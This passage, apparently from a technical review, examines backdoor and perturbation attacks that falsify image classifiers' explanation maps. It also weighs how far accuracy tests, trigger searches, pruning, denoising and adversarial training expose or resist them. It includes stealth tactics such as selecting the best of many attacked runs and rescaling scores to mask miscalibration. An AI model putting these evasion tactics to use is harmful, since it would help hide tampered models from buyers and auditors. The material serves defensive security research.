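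The composite attack changed the prediction every time. With realistic target maps, it also produced explanations closer to the target than a backdoor planted by an attacker with full control of training. This is probably because a separate perturbation for each image can do more than a single fixed trigger can. For Grad-CAM with the two artificial targets, however, retraining the network produced explanations closer to the target.

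The perturbation also hides the trigger quite well. Noppel measured the share of the trigger's pixels that had a Grad-CAM score above half the maximum. It was 95% with the trigger alone and 5% with a perturbation that aimed the map at the opposite corner. With input gradients, the share was only 2% even without the perturbation.

Noppel noticed that the false maps were least accurate near the trigger, where the attacker is not allowed to change pixels. To isolate the effect, he ran ADV² on unmanipulated networks and left one quarter of each picture untouched. For Grad-CAM, the map error was 0.137 in that quarter and about 0.10 in the others.

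The thesis gives no clean accuracy for the poisoned networks, so the loss of utility is unknown. It is probably small, because the planted copies make up about 1% of the training data and the original pictures keep their correct labels.

The false maps do not carry over to a network that the attacker cannot inspect. When Noppel tested the altered pictures on the other two poisoned networks, the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the map errors rose back to about what the trigger alone produces. For the square under Grad-CAM, the error rose from 0.073 to 0.278. Most people who supply training pictures never see the finished weights. A client in federated learning receives the shared weights in each round it joins, so the composite attack could be practical there, but Noppel tested it only on networks trained in one place.

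## Whether an accuracy test would reveal the attack

An accuracy test compares a measured score with an expected one. If the seller of an attacked classifier advertises 91.0% and the buyer measures 91.0%, nothing looks wrong, even if the network reached 91.9% before the attack. To notice the loss, the buyer needs an expected score from another source and enough test images to distinguish a real drop from random variation.

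### How many pictures it takes

A test score is only an estimate of a classifier's true accuracy, because a different set of pictures would give a slightly different score. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the typical size of the chance deviation is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Noppel and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had an accuracy of 91.9%. Their backdoors lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.0 percentage point. The standard error for a network this accurate is 0.27 points on 10,000 pictures and 0.86 points on 1,000, so the largest drop is 3.7 standard errors on the larger set and only 1.2 on the smaller.

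Suppose a buyer rejects any network that scores more than 1.645 standard errors below 91.9%, a rule that wrongly rejects 5% of honest networks. With 10,000 pictures, the buyer would reject a network whose true accuracy is 90.9% about 97% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, the buyer would reject it about 32% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.0 point, the buyer needs about 4,800 pictures. A drop of 0.5 points requires about 19,000, and a drop of 0.2 points requires about 116,000, more than eleven times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

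The next table applies this rule to the single-trigger backdoors of Noppel and colleagues, the bird backdoors of Fang and Choromanska and the retrained ImageNet networks of Heo and colleagues. It assumes that the buyer knows the original network's exact accuracy and that each reported drop in accuracy equals the true drop.

| Attacks | Test pictures | Drop that leads to rejection (points) | Networks rejected |
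|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.45 | 2 of 6 |
| Backdoors, birds | about 5,800 | 0.84–0.85 | 7 of 12 |
| Retraining without a trigger, ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.31–0.33 | 22 of 24 |

The worst of the bird attacks lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 73.3%, a drop of about 14 standard errors. Even with only 1,000 test pictures, the same drop would be nearly six standard errors. But a more ambitious attack can be harder to notice. Fang and Choromanska also trained a ResNet50 to deceive all three of their explanation methods at once. The untargeted version of this attack lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 81.1%, or 1.2 standard errors, with fooling rates from 71.6% to 98.6%.

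The ImageNet row shows that a buyer could catch nearly all of the attacked networks, because the test set is large and the accuracy of the original networks is published. This is surprising, since Heo and colleagues stress that their attacked networks are about as accurate as the originals. The regulator in their income example has no published accuracy to compare against.

### Comparing two networks picture by picture

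A buyer who knows the expected score only from a test on 10,000 other pictures must allow for sampling error in both scores. The standard error of the difference is then 0.39 points, so a drop of 1.0 point is only 2.6 standard errors.

If the buyer has the original network, it is better to run both networks on the same pictures. Most pictures are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which network is more accurate. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pictures that exactly one network classifies correctly. Let $b$ be the number that only the original gets right, and $c$ the number that only the suspect network gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these pictures is like a coin toss, and

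$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

gives the difference in standard errors.

If $b$ is 200 and $c$ is 100 on 10,000 pictures, the drop is again 1.0 point, but $z$ is now 5.8. With 1,000 pictures and the same proportions, $z$ is 1.8, just enough for the buyer to reject the network. The test detects a given drop more easily when the networks rarely disagree. If $b$ is 20 and $c$ is 0 on 10,000 pictures, $z$ is 4.5, although the drop is only 0.2 points. If $b$ is 110 and $c$ is 90, the drop is the same, but $z$ is 1.4.

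An attacker who makes small changes to the original network probably causes few disagreements, which helps the buyer. Attack papers usually report only the two accuracies, so readers can work out $b - c$ but not $b + c$.

A significant difference in accuracy can arise without an attack. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, gave a pretrained ResNet50 a new final layer and trained it further on ImageNet, in 50 separate runs with different random choices. The average accuracy was 75.48%, compared with 76.1% for the original model. A seller could therefore blame a drop of half a point on honest retraining, but that excuse would be less convincing for most of the networks of Heo and colleagues. Seven of their eight attacked ResNet50 networks scored between 73.0% and 74.7%, below Picard's range of 75.25% to 75.69%. The eighth scored 75.9%, above that range. The two training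 procedures differ, so this comparison is rough.

### When the buyer never had the original

A buyer without the original network could train another of the same design on the same data and use its accuracy as the expected score. But two training runs rarely give the same accuracy, even when neither network has been attacked.

Several researchers have measured this variation on CIFAR-10. Picard trained a nine-layer ResNet thousands of times. Summers and Dinneen (2021) used a 14-layer ResNet in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, and Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) used a 32-layer one in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. In the largest experiment, from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a ResNet 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time.

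| Network | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Highest minus lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| ResNet-9, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| ResNet-14 | 100 | 90.0 | 0.26 | – |
| ResNet-32 | 5 | 91.66 | 0.12 | – |
| ResNet, 64 passes | 60,000 | 94.42 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Noppel and colleagues attacked a ResNet20, for which 0.2 points is a reasonable guess at the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs. A buyer who trains one network for comparison has to allow for variation in both networks, which raises the figure to about 0.28 points. The buyer would still notice a loss of 1.0 point, but not the losses of 0.1 to 0.4 points that most of the single-trigger backdoors caused.

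Almost all of this variation comes from luck with a particular test set. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. Those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, which would put the standard deviation of true accuracy at roughly 0.03 points.

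An attacker can exploit random variation between training runs by training 100 attacked networks and selling the one that scores best on the public test set. The best of 100 runs typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.5 points in this case, which could hide most of the losses that Noppel and colleagues report. The gain would nearly vanish on pictures that the attacker has never seen, so a buyer should test on private ones. However, nobody has published an expected score for those.

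Asking the seller for the training code and random seed does not fully solve the problem, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the standard deviation across 50 runs with the same seed was 74% of that across runs with different seeds. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with all other sources of randomness combined. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got identical networks by fixing every random choice and training on ordinary processors, which are much slower for this work.

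Accuracy can vary far more between runs when there is little training data. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 3 points over 80 runs of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on pictures of objects. A buyer in that situation could not detect a loss of 1 point, and even a loss of 7.3 points would be only 2.4 standard deviations. Fang and Choromanska's bird networks probably vary less, because they start from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

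Often the buyer does not know the exact training procedure either and must rely on published results for similar networks. Picard notes that the original 20-layer ResNet reached 91.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five of the six single-trigger networks of Noppel and colleagues exceed that figure, and the sixth falls only slightly below it. An attacker can hide a loss of accuracy by starting from an unusually accurate network.

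### What attack papers call a small drop

Fang and Choromanska describe their networks' performance as very good because accuracy mostly fell by less than 5%, and they say the attack "escapes standard validation testing". But a buyer who knew the original accuracy would reject seven of their twelve single-method bird networks. Heo and colleagues consider drops of around 2 points in top-1 accuracy small, although their largest drop is 3.1 points. Noppel and colleagues call accuracy "stable" with losses of up to 1.0 point.

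Recent papers on backdoors that change only predictions set stricter limits. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, require that accuracy drop by at most 1%. They report that their own attack lowers it by 0.2% on average and by at most 0.5% for any class. Rival attacks lower it by over 8% on average, which they call "conspicuous".

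Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, claim that their attack lowers accuracy by less than 0.5%, but their results include drops of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on TinyImageNet. The attack poisons only 0.01% of the training data, or about ten of TinyImageNet's 100,000 training pictures. Ten pictures are unlikely to cause a 7.6-point drop, so the attacked and unattacked networks probably differed in some other way. If so, even the researchers who trained both lacked a reliable baseline.

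No fixed limit on the drop in accuracy suits every test set. A drop of 1 percentage point is about five standard errors on the ImageNet validation set, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and less than two on the bird dataset.

### Accuracy by class

A large loss in one class can have little effect on overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so the standard error for a class is about 0.86 percentage points. If an attack lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points and all the damage is in one class, that class loses 4 points, or 4.6 standard errors, while the overall drop is only 1.5 standard errors. But if the damage is spread evenly, each class loses 0.4 points, and testing the classes separately is less sensitive than testing them together. Separate tests also produce more false alarms. With a 5% risk for each of ten classes, an unattacked network has a 40% chance of failing at least one test.

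Xu and colleagues give an example where this kind of test would work well, a rival backdoor that relabels training images from one class as another. It lowered mean average precision, a score for images that can have several labels, by about 2 points overall and by about 20 points for the class whose images the attacker relabelled.

For networks with manipulated explanations, there is little evidence about accuracy in individual classes. In the two classes whose maps Heo and colleagues swapped, the largest drop was eight pictures out of 50. Even if the attacked network misclassified eight pictures that the original got right and corrected none of the original's errors, McNemar's test gives a 0.8% probability of a difference at least that large, in either direction, by chance. Across twelve such comparisons, the probability of at least one such difference is about 9%, so the drop may well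 be luck.

Fang and Choromanska published only the average AUROC over 14 chest diseases, which fell by at most 0.015. In principle, AUROC for one disease could have fallen by 0.21 while the other 13 stayed the same, which would matter a great deal to patients with that disease.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the pictures to which it assigns a class with 80% probability should belong to that class. Retraining can change the probabilities without changing which class has the highest one, so a calibration test might reveal an attack that an accuracy test does not. To run this test, the buyer needs only labelled pictures, not the original network.

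Published calibration results for networks with manipulated explanations are hard to find. Anders and colleagues, who trained the manipulated network to copy the original's outputs, measured how much the probabilities changed, but this does not show whether they became less accurate. Poor calibration would also be weak evidence of manipulation, because many unmanipulated networks are overconfident. An attacker could correct much of the miscalibration by dividing all the raw scores by a constant. This changes the probabilities but not the predictions or the pattern of any gradient map computed from the raw scores.

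### Noisy and shifted pictures

In theory, a test on altered pictures is more likely to reveal an attack on input gradients, because such an attack has to change the classifier's outputs for pictures close to the real ones. In the two-pixel example, a little noise caused many mistakes. This does not hold for every explanation method. The first two networks that Viering and colleagues built give false Grad-CAM maps with unchanged outputs, so no performance test could expose them.

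Heo and colleagues tested one attacked network, a ResNet50 with adversarial training, on pictures altered to cause mistakes. Its accuracy on these pictures held up while they falsified its Grad-CAM maps, but they continued the adversarial training during the attack, which an attacker who cared less about robustness might not do.

Fang and Choromanska tested their attacked networks on pictures they had smoothed to remove the trigger. On clean bird photographs, smoothing lowered the top-5 accuracy of networks attacked through one explanation method by 3.7 to 4.6 points for VGG19 and by 7.6 to 9.2 points for ResNet50. Fang and Choromanska do not report how the unattacked networks performed on smoothed photographs, so it is unclear whether the attacks increased these losses. Large losses on altered pictures are normal. For example, a network that Xu and colleagues backdoored scored between 77.6%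 and 84.9% on CIFAR-10 pictures after compression, colour changes or geometric distortion.

Without the original network, the buyer would also find it harder to know what score to expect. Jordan found that true accuracy varies much more between training runs when the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures. Some measures of robustness vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of pictures for which a program can prove that no small change would alter the prediction. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8% between runs, compared with 0.1% for accuracy in Picard's ImageNet experiments. A buyer using noisy pictures would therefore do best to run the suspect and original networks on the same ones and apply McNemar's test.

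### Why clean pictures cannot reveal a trigger

An accuracy score depends only on how the network classifies the test images. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored network and one without a backdoor can classify them all identically. Adding more clean images reduces the sampling error but does not change this. The test can detect only the harm that training the backdoor did to predictions on clean images.

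Ordinary pictures might contain the trigger by accident. This is practically impossible for a white square with a black border in one particular place, but people use the photo filter that Fang and Choromanska chose as a trigger. If one photograph in 1,000 had the filter, a test set of 5,800 would contain about six. The backdoor is designed to keep their labels correct, so accuracy would hardly change. Even a backdoor that made the network misclassify all six would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of a standard error.

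A common trigger is riskier for an attacker who wants to change predictions. Xu and colleagues study backdoors triggered by features found in ordinary pictures, such as the colour of the background. Test pictures with the same feature can activate the backdoor and be misclassified, which helps explain why earlier attacks of this type reduced accuracy so much.

A buyer who knew the trigger would need far fewer pictures to detect the attack. With the trigger present, one of Noppel and colleagues' networks classified 81.6% of pictures correctly, 10.3 points below its original clean accuracy. On 1,000 pictures, that drop is about 12 standard errors. The trigger probably accounts for only a small part of it.

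## Checks that go beyond accuracy, and what they cost the defender

A buyer who does not know the trigger can still search for it, try to remove it from the network, or clean every picture before classifying it. Most tools for this are meant for ordinary backdoors, which change predictions. Noppel knows of no in-depth work on detecting networks manipulated to give false explanations. Much of the evidence comes from Fang and Choromanska, who tried four existing tools on their own backdoored bird and X-ray networks.

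### Searching the network for a trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any picture to that class. An ordinary backdoor gives one class a shortcut, so the search finds an unusually small pattern for that class. The tool measures how unusual the pattern is with an anomaly index and counts a value above 2 as a detection.

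Fang and Choromanska ran Neural Cleanse on networks they had trained to deceive three explanation methods at once, and it detected none of them. This is expected, because their triggers don't change the prediction and so create no shortcut to any class. The result is little evidence of how well Neural Cleanse detects dual and explanation-preserving attacks, which do change the prediction. Neural Cleanse leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but its search has to run once per class, or 200 times for the bird networks.

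Activation clustering records the activations of the network's last hidden layer for many pictures, reduces them to two dimensions and splits the pictures into two groups. If the trigger changes the activations enough, the triggered pictures form their own group. Fang and Choromanska tested this on 320 pairs of clean and triggered pictures. They counted fewer than 5% misplaced pictures as a clear separation and more than 30% as a complete overlap (a random split would misplace about half). The method clearly separated the two kinds of picture for some networks, but in most cases it barely separated them.

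Even the clear separations are hard to use. The method needs triggered pictures. A defender would normally find these in the attacker's training data, which someone who downloads a trained network does not have. Fang and Choromanska also tested only attacked networks. Their photo filter changes the colours of the whole picture, so a network that had not been attacked might separate filtered from unfiltered photographs too.

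Pruning removes the units that are least active on clean pictures. Backdoors often rely on such units because ordinary pictures make little use of them. If pruning works, the fooling rate drops to zero before accuracy suffers. In these experiments, however, the fooling rates of the frame attacks stayed high until accuracy had fallen significantly, and pruning sometimes even raised those of the untargeted attacks. Noppel points out that pruning relies on individual units responding strongly to the trigger, and nobody knows whether they do in backdoors that change only the explanation. The reason is simpler for VisualBackProp, whose maps do not depend on the layer that Fang and Choromanska pruned.

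Pruning can also have drawbacks for the defender. The usual version, fine-pruning, alternates pruning with further training on clean pictures. According to *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), a paper on ordinary backdoors, fine-pruning severely lowers accuracy when the defender has only a few clean pictures.

### Cleaning every picture

The fourth tool, total-variation denoising, smooths a picture by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels. The defender does not know which pictures carry a trigger, and so must denoise every picture. For the X-rays, Fang and Choromanska required an AUROC of at least 0.80 and denoised as strongly as this seemed to allow. The table compares the results with those for the same networks without denoising. For the attacks on all three methods, the fooling rate is an average over the methods.

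| Method under attack | Goal | Fooling rate before (%) | Fooling rate after (%) | Clean AUROC before | Clean AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Frame | 83.7 | 17.5 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| Grad-CAM | Untargeted | 88.0 | 53.8 | 0.828 | 0.810 |
| Input gradients | Frame | 75.0 | 19.6 | 0.822 | 0.809 |
| Input gradients | Untargeted | 63.1 | 27.1 | 0.831 | 0.814 |
| VisualBackProp | Frame | 94.0 | 15.7 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
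| VisualBackProp | Untargeted | 99.2 | 73.7 | 0.836 | 0.810 |
| All three | Frame | 92.1 | 30.0 | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| All three | Untargeted | 97.3 | 77.9 | 0.836 | 0.813 |

Denoising helped in every case, most of all against the frame. But a map that no longer resembles a frame may still be wrong. The success rates of the untargeted attacks fell less, and they are better evidence of whether the original map came back, because an untargeted attack fails only if the originally important pixels regain their scores.

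Denoising lowered clean AUROC by 0.013 to 0.026. In seven of the eight cases, it lowered AUROC more than the attack had. For example, the attacks on all three methods had lowered AUROC by 0.001 and 0.002, and denoising lowered it by a further 0.023 and 0.026.

On the bird photographs, denoising reduced accuracy and did almost nothing to stop the attacks, because the trigger is a photo filter and smoothing does not undo a change of colour. Across the twelve attacks on a single method, the fooling rate never fell by more than 12.4 percentage points, and in five cases it rose slightly.

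Noppel added random noise to the images to disrupt the square trigger of a dual attack on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy began to drop at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate did not begin to drop until 2.5. Noise strong enough to stop the attack would therefore have ruined the classifier's accuracy first.

SentiNet and Februus use saliency maps to locate backdoor triggers. In experiments by Noppel and colleagues, they largely failed when the backdoor kept the map looking normal. Februus paints over the highlighted part of each image, and this alone lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven percentage points in Noppel's thesis.

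### Comparing several explanation methods

An attacker has to choose which explanation method to deceive, and a defender can use a different one. The attacks of Heo and colleagues on Grad-CAM, for instance, rarely affected LRP. Noppel measured how well the single-trigger backdoors on CIFAR-10 carry over. The table gives the mean squared error between the triggered map and the attacker's square, on the scale where two unrelated maps have an error of about 2:

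| Attack trained against | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |

Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM both add up the same activation maps with different weights, so an attack on one partly works on the other. Attacks on either method don't usefully transfer to input gradients, or the reverse. A defender should therefore combine methods that work in different ways. The defender could also pick a method at random for each check, or average the maps of several methods.

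However, maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM look very different even for a network that nobody has manipulated, so disagreement between two maps does not prove an attack. The defender needs to know how much disagreement is normal, and the best way to learn this is from an unmanipulated network.

A more serious objection is that an attacker can prepare for several methods. Fang and Choromanska trained single networks to deceive Grad-CAM, input gradients and VisualBackProp together. The last three columns give the fooling rates in percent:

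| Network | Goal | Clean accuracy (%) or AUROC before | After | Grad-CAM | Input gradients | VisualBackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | Frame | 80.6 | 75.0 | 97.7 | 53.7 | 99.8 |
| VGG19, birds | Untargeted | 80.6 | 76.8 | 95.4 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| ResNet50, birds | Frame | 81.7 | 80.1 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 99.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | Untargeted | 81.7 | 81.1 | 98.6 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | Frame | 0.837 | 0.835 | 96.8 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
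| DenseNet121, X-rays | Untargeted | 0.837 | 0.836 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

A defender who compares all three maps is deceived only if all three are false for the same picture. Fang and Choromanska do not report how often that happens, but their figures put limits on it. On ResNet50 with the frame target, the three failure rates add up to 5.5%, so all three maps were false for at least 94.5% of the pictures. On VGG19 with the same target, all three were false for between 51.2% and 53.7% of the pictures, and comparing methods would have exposed nearly half of the false explanations.

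Deceiving three explanation methods did not reduce accuracy more than deceiving the hardest one. For ResNet50 with the frame target, the attack on all three methods had a clean accuracy of 80.1% and a fooling rate of 95.7% for input gradients, compared with 77.7% and 43.5% for the attack on input gradients alone. The attack on input gradients alone was evidently far from the best possible, so its accuracy loss overstates how much accuracy an attacker has to give up.

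Noppel also trained networks against three methods at once, with similar success. The reported clean accuracies range from 87% to 96% and are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only 100 pictures, too few to measure a loss of one or two points.

Noppel considers it impossible in practice for an attacker to prepare for every explanation method. The defender's choice of method can also force the attacker to give up more accuracy. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, is the clearest example. It weakened the false map only slightly on a network attacked through plain input gradients. But when Noppel trained backdoors against SmoothGrad itself, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points, to between 89.2% and 90.1%, compared with a loss of at most 1.0 point for backdoors against the other methods. On 10,000 test pictures, a drop of 1.8 points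 is more than six standard errors, so a buyer who knew the original accuracy would notice it. The defender needs extra computation to process the many copies. Switching to a variant of the method the attacker targeted, such as DiffGradCAM, takes less computation but is untested against an attacker who expects it.

### Comparing the network with a trusted copy

Comparing a model's explanation maps with those of an unmanipulated copy works well against an attacker who falsifies the map of every image. It works less well against the backdoors of Noppel and colleagues, which keep the maps of images without the trigger close to the originals. Some differences remain, but legitimate further training would also change the maps somewhat.

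A buyer who has a trusted copy of the original network could simply use it, so the comparison is most useful when the suspect network is supposed to differ from the original, for example because a contractor has trained it further for the buyer's own task. But then it is hard to tell which differences are legitimate.

The same problem affects comparisons of the weights. Checking for any difference between two files that should be identical is easy and reliable, but when the files are expected to differ, the defender has to judge whether the weights changed more than they should have. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, measured these changes in 36 networks attacked with the three types of backdoor that Noppel and colleagues had introduced. They compared each layer before and after the attack using an index that is 1 for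 highly similar weights.

The result depended on batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the activations between layers. It subtracts a stored mean $\hat\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ and then applies two learned numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\, \frac{z - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma} + \beta$$

The attack changed the weights of every layer only slightly in networks with batch normalisation, but much more in networks without it. When Kadir and colleagues kept batch normalisation but prevented the attack from changing its parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the changes were in between. They conclude that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ absorb part of the attack and that even a negligible change in the batch normalisation layers may be enough to encode an attack. The size of the weight changes is therefore a poor indicator of an attack in networks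 with batch normalisation, which include the ResNets used in most of these experiments.

Kadir and colleagues also based a defence on this finding. The defender discards the received network's $\gamma$, $\beta$ and stored averages, and normalises each activation map with the mean and standard deviation of the images being processed. This requires no training. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it lowered the attack success rate by about 99% and the error between the defended maps and the original ones by 91%.

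These are the best results of any defence against explanation backdoors discussed here, but ordinary predictions also rely on the discarded numbers, so a defender would have to measure clean accuracy again after the change. The new averages also depend on which pictures the network processes together, so the prediction for one picture could in principle change with the others in its batch. Noppel adds that the defence changes the architecture, and that nobody knows whether it would work against an attacker who anticipated it.

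In federated learning, the server has no trusted copy of the final network to compare with, but averaging rules that limit unusual updates can restore part of the original maps.

### Training the network to withstand altered pictures

None of these checks addresses an attacker who leaves the network alone and alters each picture slightly. The standard defence against such attacks on predictions is adversarial training. The defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered pictures correctly:

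$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. The formula has no term that involves explanations.

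Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether this nevertheless protects Grad-CAM maps. They started from three ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57%, and tried three well-known versions of adversarial training. PGD-AT follows the formula directly. TRADES trains on clean pictures and adds a penalty if the predictions for the clean and altered versions differ. MART applies a similar penalty more strongly to pictures that are harder for the network to classify.

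The researchers compared these with six defences designed for explanations. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART extend the three ordinary versions by attacking the map during training and penalising changes to it. RAR is an earlier method of the same kind. ATEX and CRC also train on altered pictures but do not search for the worst possible alteration. For the final test, they retuned the attack for every defended network, so the defences faced an attacker who knew them well.

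The next table shows results for prediction-preserving attacks with the square as target, and the time for one pass through the training data on two graphics cards. The times for X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR come from training against dual attacks, but training against other attacks takes about as long.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Fooling rate (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
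| None | 91.9 | 99.8 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 | 99.9 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1 | 0.2 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5 | 69.2 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 120 |

All three versions of ordinary adversarial training cut the fooling rate to almost zero (rounded to 0% in the paper's text). Five of the six purpose-built defences did far worse, and two of them had almost no effect. Ordinary adversarial training also took the least computing time. Ten passes took about 15 minutes, whereas ATEX's 200 passes would take about 42 hours at the measured speed.

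Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why a defence that ignores explanations protects them so well. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM depends on activations deep inside the network, and training the network to keep its prediction when the picture changes slightly may also keep those activations steady. That would make the explanation hard for an attacker to change.

Adversarial training severely reduces clean accuracy, by between 12.1 points for TRADES and 17.3 for MART, or at least 1,210 additional mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures. On the same dataset and type of network, Noppel and colleagues' backdoors that target a single explanation method other than SmoothGrad reduce accuracy by at most 1.0 point, or 100 additional mistakes. Attacks that only alter pictures, which adversarial training is meant to stop, don't reduce clean accuracy at all.

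In return, the defender also gets some protection for predictions. Under a dual attack with the square as target, the undefended networks classified none of the pictures correctly, and those with ordinary adversarial training classified 31.5% to 38.0% correctly. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many pictures the attacker alters. If the share is $q$, TRADES and the undefended network are equally accurate overall when

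$$79.8\,(1-q) + 31.5\,q = 91.9\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q \approx 0.28$. For PGD-AT and MART, the break-even share is about 0.31. A defender who expects fewer attacks than that would make more mistakes with the defence than without it. Some mistakes matter much more than others, of course, and the calculation puts no value on correct explanations.

X-TRADES was trained specifically against prediction-preserving attacks, and there it seems to offer a better trade-off, with a fooling rate of 0.2% for a loss of only 3.8 points. Under a dual attack, its maps stayed almost intact but it classified only 3.0% of the pictures correctly, so the defender would see a reasonable explanation of a wrong prediction.

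Noppel describes a wider dilemma that this outcome reflects. A defence that keeps the map stable when the picture changes hinders an attacker who wants to alter the map, but helps one who wants to change the prediction without changing the map. Requiring the map to change whenever the prediction changes would hinder the second attacker but help one who wants to change both. Stable maps can also be uninformative. Hahnemann and colleagues note that a network could satisfy RAR's penalty perfectly by giving the same map for every picture.

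Adversarial training also changes the maps of clean pictures. Hahnemann and colleagues call the change minimal because the mean squared error between the original and new maps is at most 0.047. However, the structural similarity between them is only 0.50 to 0.58. A defender can therefore no longer use the old maps as a reference, although the new ones are not necessarily wrong, since the network itself has changed.

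These results come from one collection of tiny pictures, one very small network design and one explanation method, so it is unclear how far they extend. Computing time was the main obstacle to broader tests, since the experiments took about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger networks and datasets, though the loss of accuracy might be larger or smaller there. Within the setting tested, the protection was fairly general. Networks that trained against a false map of the left half of the picture also withstood attacks aiming for the right half, with fooling rates of at most 1.0%.

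The experiments show no protection against backdoors. Adversarial training prepares a network for changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, and a white square or a photo filter changes the picture far more than that. An attacker who controls the weights can also retrain the network after the defender has finished, as Heo and colleagues did with an adversarially trained ResNet50.
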